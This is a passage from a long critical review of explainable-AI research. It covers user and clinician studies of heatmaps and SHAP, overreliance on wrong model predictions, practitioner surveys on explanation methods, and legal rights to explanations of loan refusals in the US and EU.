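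Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the system more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. After accounting for these beliefs, greater transparency was associated with fewer such switches.

The evidence that showing an explanation caused overreliance is much weaker than this summary suggests. The published correlations imply that people with SHAP values made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars than people without them, and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Chance could easily produce either difference. The rest of the argument relies on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the task, so some may have rated the model as competent because they had already followed it several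 times. Overall, perceived transparency was equally associated with helpful and harmful switches, as one would expect if people who felt they understood the model simply followed it more.

The same data show why a correlation between trust and explainability can mislead. Perceived transparency correlated with trust in the model's competence at 0.77, but the same people rated both, and someone who viewed the system favourably might have given both high ratings. Whether people had actually received explanations correlated with trust at only 0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. The model was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, so even a strong increase in trust would have been unwarranted.

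### Whether the user can check the answer

The results may be mixed because explanations differ in how far they let people check the output. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, attributes this view to Fok and Weld, who concluded in an earlier review that explanations help only to the extent that they let users verify a prediction.

When a heatmap highlights one corner of a circuit board, a worker can compare that corner with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. The heatmap doesn't prove that the board is defective, but the worker no longer has to search all of it. A bar chart might show that a person's occupation has a large negative weight in a prediction of income, but the user already knows the occupation. They hardly need the bar if they also know how much that occupation pays, and without knowing that they can't judge whether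 the weight is sensible.

On this account, heatmaps should help most when the evidence is hard to find but easy to recognise. They should do little when people can see the answer without help, or when they must still work out the answer after finding the right region. Müller's review of 68 user studies with heatmaps broadly fits this account. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a negative effect and 33 no effect, and some reported more than one of these. Heatmaps were fairly useful for finding faults in a model but seldom helped people classify images themselves.

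Heatmaps did not help people estimate someone's age from a photograph. As Müller points out, people probably knew which parts of a face to look at but not how to convert wrinkles into a number of years. Heatmaps also did not help people recognise everyday objects, a task that needs no search. But they did not help experts find mines in sonar images either, which would seem to require a search. In another experiment, one kind of heatmap helped chess players choose a move, while two others made them play worse.

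Senoner and colleagues repeated their factory experiment with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised these novices' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. If the benefit had depended on judging the model's reasoning against expert knowledge, as they had proposed, the novices should have gained much less. The novices may have gained nearly as much because anyone can see a missing component if they look in the right place.

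A highlighted region only helps the user check what the model has found. If the model misses a defect, the heatmap may highlight nothing, and the user still has to search the rest of the image, perhaps less carefully than before. The chess players sometimes overlooked important pieces that the heatmap did not highlight.

The argument from ease of checking is plausible, but most of this evidence comes from comparing tasks that also differ in participants, display and model quality. A proper test would change only how easily people can check the output.

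### What checking costs

People may skip a check even when it is possible. Chen and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the model. In a simple version of this account, a check is worth making if

q · r · v > c,

where q is the chance that the model is wrong, r the chance that the check exposes the error, v the value of a right answer and c the cost of the check.

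The stakes in online experiments are often tiny. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed a loan-approval experiment in which participants earned 12 pence for each correct answer and the model was wrong on half of the cases. If studying the explanation exposed one error in three, each check would be worth 12 · ½ · ⅓ = 2 pence on average, so a user who skipped it would be behaving sensibly. A loan officer has more at stake, so results from such experiments may exaggerate how often professionals would defer to the model.

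An explanation can affect both sides of the inequality. A heatmap that shortens the search lowers c, but an explanation that makes the model look competent lowers the user's estimate of q, and then even an easy check may not seem worth making. In the factory, workers with heatmaps caught more of the model's errors and took no longer (4.9 seconds per image, compared with 5.0 without heatmaps), as expected if the heatmaps made checking easier. The radiologists took no longer with heatmaps either, but they accepted slightly more errors.

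Cau and Spano's results give a slight reason to doubt that effort is the main obstacle. If it were, people who enjoy effortful thinking should benefit most from explanations, but the study found the reverse in combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications using either feature contributions or a summary of the model's rules. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking accepted fewer wrong outputs with feature contributions than with the summary, while those who enjoy it a lot accepted more. However, this result comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041), and the acceptance rates in the paper's text don't match its regression table.

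Designers can also make people think before they see the explanation, for instance by slowing them down. Chen and colleagues report that in work by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced overreliance, but people liked the system less because it took more effort to use.

### How accurate the model is

The contrast between the factory and income tasks is partly due to how often the models were right. The factory's model classified 97.5% of the boards correctly. The income model was 80.8% accurate on new cases, but only 62.5% of the predictions participants saw were correct, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong ones to study overreliance.

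With LIME, people agreed with correct income predictions 13 percentage points more often than when deciding alone, and with wrong ones 23 points more often. By the formula, these effects nearly cancel out at a model accuracy of 62.5%, leaving people half a point less accurate than they were alone. With the same acceptance rates and a model accuracy of 80.8%, they would have been about 6 points more accurate than alone. The headline result would have changed from "no benefit" to "clear benefit" although people were no better at spotting errors.

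The radiologists' results depend on accuracy in the same way. Their model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, which gives a gain of about 8 points in the overall share of correct decisions. If the model had been right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would have given a gain of 1.4 points. These calculations are rough, because people may overrule a model more once they notice it is often wrong.

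Haag could not test across studies whether the model's accuracy mattered, because too few studies reported it or varied it enough. Müller's review provides some indirect evidence that it does. When people had to classify images themselves, heatmaps helped only if the model was right. Several studies also found that heatmaps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. In one of them, heatmaps increased agreement with the model's low-confidence predictions and reduced agreement with its high-confidence ones.

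## Studies with clinicians

Senoner and colleagues compared radiologists who saw a heatmap with radiologists who saw only the model's score. Few studies with clinicians make such a comparison, and many only ask doctors what they think of an explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of models for medical images, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, most often Grad-CAM, and 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. Only four took place in real or near-real care.

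Ud Din and colleagues rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 31 a high risk, a total of 52 instead of 51. They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however good its design. The rating therefore combines the imprecision of small samples with the misleading results of bad comparisons, which larger samples would not fix.

### What counted as a benefit

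The table shows how Ud Din and colleagues classified the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

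The third row is weaker evidence that explanations improve diagnosis than it appears, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with either AI that gave no explanation or no AI at all. For example, they list as positive a study in which neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. They later cite the same study as evidence that the heatmap added nothing. The second reading is better, because nearly all of the gain came from the prediction.

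Newer studies have similar problems. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they read every scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so the second look may explain some of the improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it couldn't measure overreliance.

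### Adding a heatmap to a prediction

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to judge whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a SmoothGrad heatmap and gave a final answer. Six of the neurosurgeons dropped out before the end.

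The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The first increase is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and the second is not (p = 0.35). Over 25 scans, the second increase amounts to one more correct answer for every five surgeons. The model alone was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88.0%, so the surgeons with both aids were about as accurate as if they had accepted every prediction.

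The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, which gave them extra time to think but may also have made them reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice. Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best in their automatic tests of faithfulness, so a poor choice of method does not obviously explain the results. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of the changes that surgeons made after seeing the heatmap were wrong.

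Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, compared separate groups instead. They asked 31 medical geneticists to label each of 18 photographs of children with one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". After a first answer, 18 geneticists saw the model's probabilities. The other 13 also saw a heatmap and a score for the eyes, nose and mouth, both from DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input. The experimenters chose the photographs so that the model was right on 12 and wrong on 6. The table gives the change in accuracy from first to second answer, in percentage points.

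| | Probabilities only | Probabilities and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| Model right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Model wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |

Wrong predictions misled both groups equally. The heatmaps may have affected confidence more than accuracy. Geneticists who saw them became more confident than the other group when the model was right and lost more confidence when it was wrong, as one would want. But the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance, and the accuracy results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

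In another low-risk study, described by Ud Din and colleagues, Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians assess breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The clinicians were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest AI display. In a smaller experiment, coloured heatmaps did not help 16 orthopaedists. These results fit the small average effect that Haag found across fields, and they make the radiologists' gain in Senoner and colleagues' study look like an exception.

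### Wrong suggestions and biased models

Clinicians most need help when the model is wrong. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to examine 15 mammograms and score each breast from 1 to 5 on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists could open an AI suggestion for each breast, but the researchers had deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. The radiologists gave the right score for 78% of the breasts with a right suggestion and 28% of those with a wrong one. The experiment had no control group without AI suggestions, so some of this gap may exist because the breasts with wrong suggestions were harder to score. But the radiologists mostly erred in the same direction as the suggestions, which is hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced them.

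Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their diagnostic errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

This experiment gives only limited evidence that heatmaps don't reduce overreliance, though Ud Din and colleagues cite it as evidence from 92 radiologists. Four of its seven groups saw both kinds of explanation and tested the effect of videos about AI, so if the groups were of equal size, the comparison of explanations involved about 40 radiologists. The reported comparison also covers all errors, not just the acceptance of wrong suggestions. The experimenters made up the suggestions instead of using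 a model, and a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps around the areas most likely to look diseased. Such drawings can direct attention, but they can't reveal that a model has relied on the wrong thing.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), tested that kind of revelation in an experiment. It had 457 participants, more than half as many as all 51 reviewed studies combined. According to The Hospitalist, they were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They read two descriptions without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Of the participants, 226 were randomly assigned to see image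 explanations with the predictions, and 231 to see only the predictions.

Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions, and explanations did not offset the harm.

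The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions a model that relied on signs irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and the explanations exposed this by highlighting those signs. DeGrave and colleagues had treated similar highlights on X-rays as a reason to investigate. A clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the model is unreliable in this case, and then reach a diagnosis without it. The experiment doesn't show which of these steps failed. It used written cases, so the clinicians couldn't order a test or ask a colleague, but it is the strongest evidence so far that a visible clue to a model's fault may not protect users.

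Ud Din and colleagues report that physicians in an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

People may still learn that a model is poor. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students heatmaps and diagnoses from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The participants' trust fell appropriately over the session, but the feedback did not help them when the model was wrong. Each participant saw only three examinations.

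### Two reports from hospitals

Ud Din and colleagues give great weight to a deployment in emergency departments. They report that 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps. They call it the only prospective deployment in real care, although they list three others in the same category. Their account also differs in more important ways from the original report, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020).

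Carlile and colleagues made a heatmap available with chest X-rays at two hospitals in San Diego during the first wave of COVID-19. They asked physicians three short questions during their work, but did not compare diagnoses before and after. They collected 202 responses from 24 senior physicians and 21 residents. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said the heatmap had contributed to a decision. Physicians mentioned the treatment plan in 12 of these, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in 6. Several physicians reported ordering a COVID-19 test because of the AI, and some of those tests were positive.

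So physicians reported that the heatmap seldom affected the final diagnosis, but it did affect care. These figures could be too high or too low, because physicians could ignore the survey and had no independent record to check their memory against. The study also didn't test explanations in the sense used here, because the map was the prediction itself. It came from a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia at each point of the image, not from Grad-CAM. Carlile and colleagues displayed the map instead of a single number so that physicians would interpret it along with everything else they knew about the patient.

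The main positive result from clinical care comes from a study by Liu and colleagues. Clinicians at three centres used a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps in real time to grade narrowing of the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, from ultrasound videos. Ud Din and colleagues report a significant improvement in diagnosis, but they do not include the study among the eight at low risk of bias. They also give neither the size of the improvement nor any comparison with clinicians who saw only the model's grade. The result suggests that a system with heatmaps can help in practice, but it leaves open whether the heatmaps contributed.

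The results of the two studies could both hold in the same hospital, because one measured diagnostic accuracy and the other asked physicians whether a map had influenced them. Ud Din and colleagues instead treat the studies as contradictory and suggest that the results differed because of the specialty or the design of the explanation.

### What clinicians say

Clinicians often speak well of importance vectors when researchers ask them. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, the participants saw three explanations in random order:

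- an importance vector from Integrated Gradients, with a typical patient as the baseline
- a counterfactual, which replaced some of the patient's measurements with values that would bring the risk below a threshold
- a rule, such as a set of minimum values for heart rate and oxygen supply that keep the predicted risk high almost whatever the other measurements are.

All three types of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. The importance vector had the clearest effects, and it also changed participants' views of which features were important more than the other two types did. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types together.

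The comparison favoured the importance vector in two ways. Its display included every feature that appeared in the other two explanations, and showed 5.6 features on average, against 3.8 for each of the others. Brown and colleagues also measured influence by asking participants to rank the five most important features, and an importance vector is already such a ranking. Asking participants which treatment might lower the risk could have favoured the counterfactual. Both the model and an expert rated all five patients as high risk, so greater trust was warranted in these cases, but the study can't show whether trust would have been just as great for a false alarm.

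Heart specialists had similar preferences. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in Germany about a prototype that uses laboratory values to warn of worsening heart failure. Most preferred the SHAP chart because they could take it in at a glance. They found the rules superficial. They liked that counterfactuals suggested what to do, but Haas and colleagues warn against basing treatment on them without careful limits. A counterfactual shows which changes in laboratory values would lower the model's estimate, but a drug that corrects a value may not treat the underlying illness.

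In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists used a simulated AI system to judge how far lung cancers had spread. They were more willing to adopt it with any of three kinds of explanation than with none.

Geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study gave the heatmaps an average usefulness rating of −0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, and over a third gave the lowest possible score, although Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as showing high satisfaction. The geneticists rated the model's probabilities positively. In free comments, 9 of 13 geneticists in the group without heatmaps called the AI helpful, compared with 3 of 11 in the group with them.

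### Why ratings and diagnoses diverge

A clinician can judge whether a chart is clear without knowing whether the prediction is right. The chart improves the diagnosis only if it leads the clinician to correct a wrong answer or keep a right one they would otherwise have changed. In Jin and colleagues' study, the surgeons had already gained most of the model's possible benefit before they saw the heatmap. Any further benefit had to come mainly from recognising the three wrong predictions, and a high clarity rating doesn't show whether the heatmap helped them do that.

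Ratings also tend to measure agreement with the rater's own judgement. Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged only 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7. These are illustrative examples, and Jin and colleagues are unsure of the second tumour's true grade. But the problem is general, because a heatmap can correctly cover the tumour whichever grade the model predicts. A good match with the surgeon's own idea of where to look therefore does little to confirm the grade.

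Two photographs from the genetics study show how a heatmap can help or harm. For a child with Noonan syndrome, the heatmap highlighted the eyes, whose downward slant is a classic sign, and the geneticists who saw it improved more than the others. For a child with Kabuki syndrome, the model wrongly predicted a different syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which are a clue to Kabuki syndrome, but the geneticists who saw it did worse than those who saw only the probabilities. An expert on the team suspected that many of them didn't know the sign, which the heatmap located but didn't explain.

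Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. Similarly, in the experiments with lay people, how well people felt they understood a model was a poor guide to whether they could predict its output.

Clinicians' ratings are useful for finding out whether they will open an explanation at all, and strong complaints can reveal a real fault. But ratings are at best weakly related to benefit. In Sümer and colleagues' study of geneticists, the correlation between how useful someone found a heatmap and how much their answer improved was 0.15.

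### Examples and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps. Example-based explanations show similar past cases, or altered images that would change the prediction. Concept-based explanations describe the prediction in medical terms, such as whether a scan shows the right anatomical landmarks. The idea is reasonable, because both can supply some of the meaning that a highlighted region lacks, but the evidence for it is weak.

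The best-designed study in favour of examples, by Mertes and colleagues, randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images, LIME or LRP. The group that saw altered images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among their 861 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues also mostly emphasise the kind of ratings that they rightly distrust when those ratings favour heatmaps. The clinicians whom Brown and colleagues surveyed preferred importance vectors to counterfactuals, at least for tables of measurements.

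The evidence on diagnosis comes from smaller studies. In one, 16 clinicians improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when shown similar cases. In another, ten clinicians did better when they saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* tested typical example images with nine radiologists, but together with the model's estimate of cancer risk, so it can't separate their effects. In the largest study of concepts, which again reports ratings, 46 clinicians at six hospitals considered explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases.

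Some of the failures that Ud Din and colleagues attribute to heatmaps came partly from other kinds of explanation. They cite a study in which six clinicians became more confident in both right and wrong predictions, but the explanations in that study were typical examples and medical attributes. They also cite a study in which ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions even when these were deliberately wrong. That rate applied to every explanation format in the experiment, and Haas and colleagues describe three formats, only one of which was SHAP.

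The most direct comparison comes from studies of prostate scans. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places, and a companion study with ten radiologists found no improvement in detecting lesions. In a separate study, seven radiologists gave better ratings to a system that explained its predictions in medical concepts, and they also scored the scans more accurately with it. The studies used different designs, so the second system may simply have located lesions better. A fair test would give clinicians the same predictions, some of them wrong, and randomly assign each clinician to see a heatmap, similar cases, medical concepts or no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found that even simple comparisons between types of explanation on the same clinical task are rare.

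## Surveys of practitioners and the legal right to an explanation

Surveys suggest that many of the researchers and data scientists who compute importance vectors don't know how to check an explanation or what its numbers mean. Clinicians, who usually see vectors that someone else has computed, are probably less able to judge them.

### Thirty-four projects

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people who had used explanation methods about a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers to many of the questions.

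| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Checked them with a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
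| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Said the explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |
| Said they helped moderately | 32.4% |

The users of feature attribution named 16 techniques, and eight of the 34 respondents said they had not known which explanation method to choose.

The survey is so small that its percentages are only rough. Even with a random sample, a result of 44% would be consistent with a true share of about 30% to 60%. But 24 of the respondents worked in academia and only six in industry, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The survey shows that these difficulties exist but does not establish how common they are in companies.

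The reports of benefit are even weaker evidence because, as with clinicians' favourable opinions, people can value an explanation without having understood it. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the explanations had helped at least moderately and 15 didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven gave both answers. They may have been right about the benefit, for example if an explanation led them to a fault that they then confirmed in the data, but they had no dependable way to tell whether the explanation was accurate.

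Moshkovitz and colleagues draw two conclusions that their survey doesn't support. They write that explanations rarely influence real workflows, although most of their respondents reported a benefit and only 13 reported trouble fitting explanations into their work. They also suggest that practitioners ignore quantitative measures because nobody has shown that these matter in practice. But they didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and some may not have known about the measures.

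### Explanation papers without users

In a second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% had a new method as their main contribution, 56% reported tests of faithfulness, and only 11% reported a user study.

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12% would be larger than the 11% of papers with user studies, so the 11% could be far from the true share, although it is probably easier to tell whether a paper reports a user study than to answer most of the other questions. The share was higher, between 19% and 20%, in smaller samples from one conference on computer vision and one on language. Still, only a very large error would change the general finding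 that most researchers propose methods without testing them on people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into establishing what an explanation is for and whether it works. They propose five questions for judging a paper:

1. Does it define precisely what the explanation should achieve?
2. Could an experiment refute its claims?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits that aim?
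4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Do the intended users try the explanation in that use?

If a user study is impractical, they would accept an automatic score, but only once researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do the same task. That condition is sensible because Colin and colleagues found that the deletion score had little relation to how much a heatmap helped people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try new ones instead of building theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not more theorems about the old ones. Another is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. They reply that careful foundations will bring larger gains in the long run, but they offer little evidence for this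 prediction.

The third objection is that theory followed practice in deep learning and may do so here. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see accuracy rise, and that explanation research has none. This is their best argument, though it is less true once someone specifies the task. Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment measured how many defective boards workers caught with and without heatmaps, which is as clear a signal as accuracy. But a gain in inspecting circuit boards is only weak evidence about how explanations would affect loan decisions.

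### Data scientists and the score axis

Researchers had found problems among expert users years earlier. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted incomes from census records. Some used SHAP to explain it, while others had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can be plotted directly.

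The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38, and the plots showed the jump. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One saw that 38 had the largest positive influence and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise, but they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

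Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. When asked what the score axis on a plot of a single prediction represented, 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% partly. About 23% repeated the axis label, and 55% were wrong, often taking the score for the model's prediction. The score is a feature's contribution to the prediction, so a person who makes this mistake can't use the plot properly. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, and some people may have given short answers because they were tired, since the survey took about 44 minutes.

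The researchers showed some participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were rightly less confident in the model, but rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

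Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, watched ten practitioners use a different explanation tool. Most answered the questions successfully but struggled with background concepts, such as the probability of a class before seeing any evidence. They recommend better tutorials, even for experts. Kaur and colleagues' participants also had a tutorial, so a tutorial alone may not be enough.

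### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Many practitioners compute several importance vectors for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They mostly ignored differences in the size of the numbers, which they knew were on different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

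One practitioner saw a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and concluded that the prediction should be trusted only if the first explanation was used. Both explanations could be correct, because one method may have measured the effect of a small change and the other the difference from an average applicant. These can have opposite signs, as with the iris petals.

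In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether a defendant had a high risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose which explanation to rely on, if either. They picked an estimator of Shapley values in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition.

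Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because it favours the one that makes the model look sensible. When gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, one participant took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible might have missed a real fault.

In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, five had no method and two used a measure such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups when they report a figure of 86%. This sample is too small to show how the profession behaves, but nothing in the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practice has become more systematic.

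### Explanations for a hospital's nurses

These studies involved experts, but Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, gave explanations to the people affected by a system's output. At a hospital in Taiwan, a model predicted how much work each of 156 nurses could take on, and a second program used the predictions to draw up the monthly schedule. The model predicts a number instead of a class, but SHAP works the same way for both. After an hour's training, nurses could look up the SHAP values for their own prediction.

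Just over half the nurses (82, or 52.6%) viewed an explanation at least once per scheduling cycle. Nurses who looked more often tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look, and that they didn't test whether anyone read the values correctly. In a questionnaire, 122 nurses said the explanations had helped them understand their shifts. At least 40 of them had viewed explanations less than once per cycle, so the answers may partly reflect goodwill towards the system.

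The nurses had good reason to like the new system. Under the old manual schedules, the least experienced nurses made up 27% of the staff but worked 42% of the night shifts. Under the new system, their share of night shifts fell to 27%, and the share of preferences met rose from 72% to 88%. Every department got the new schedules and the explanations together, so the study can't separate their effects. It therefore didn't test Shia and colleagues' view that nurses would probably not have kept using the system without SHAP.

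The SHAP values also don't fully explain why a nurse has to work on Saturday night. They explain her predicted capacity for work, but her shift also depends on staffing rules, the program's priorities and what other nurses asked for. One manager said complaints had fallen because she could show people the SHAP explanation. Fewer complaints are welcome if the schedule is fair, but an explanation that people don't understand could also discourage justified complaints.

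### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lawmakers have tried to ensure that people get explanations they can use to challenge a decision. If a bank relies on a model to refuse a woman a loan, what it must tell her depends on where she lives.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal, with no exception for complex models. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the bank to state the principal reasons and does not allow it to say only that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the bank actually considered or scored. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

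Both procedures produce an importance vector and differ only in the baseline. In an example with invented numbers, a simple system adds up points and approves anyone with at least 45.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Debts | 8 | 17 | 18 |
| Credit history | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 55 | 47 |

Compared with all applicants, she loses 12 points on income, 9 on debts and 4 on credit history, so the main reason is her income. Compared with those who just passed, she loses 5, 10 and 2, so the main reason is her debts. These losses are exactly the Shapley values for the two baselines, with the sign reversed. Both lists are accurate and the bank may send either, but she can't tell from either one what to do. Matching the comparison group's average on the main factor alone would bring her to 42 points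 in the first case and 40 in the second, and the bank would still refuse her.

An importance vector can therefore meet the American duty, as long as it describes the model the bank used. The version of SHAP that fills in missing features from correlated ones could lead the bank to give a false reason, such as the postcode in the earlier example, which the loan model never used.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An automated assessment had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other reasons. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published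 by BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, the court required a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles" actually used to reach the result.

According to the judgment, a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. In the points system, a vector with its baseline and the pass mark comes close to meeting this standard, because she can work out what a gain of 10 points would do. She can't do this for a model whose features interact, and the theorems on complete and linear methods show that she can't read even the direction of a change from the vector alone. The bank would have to run the model again with altered inputs and report the results. The ruling still stands, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in 2026 that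 proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

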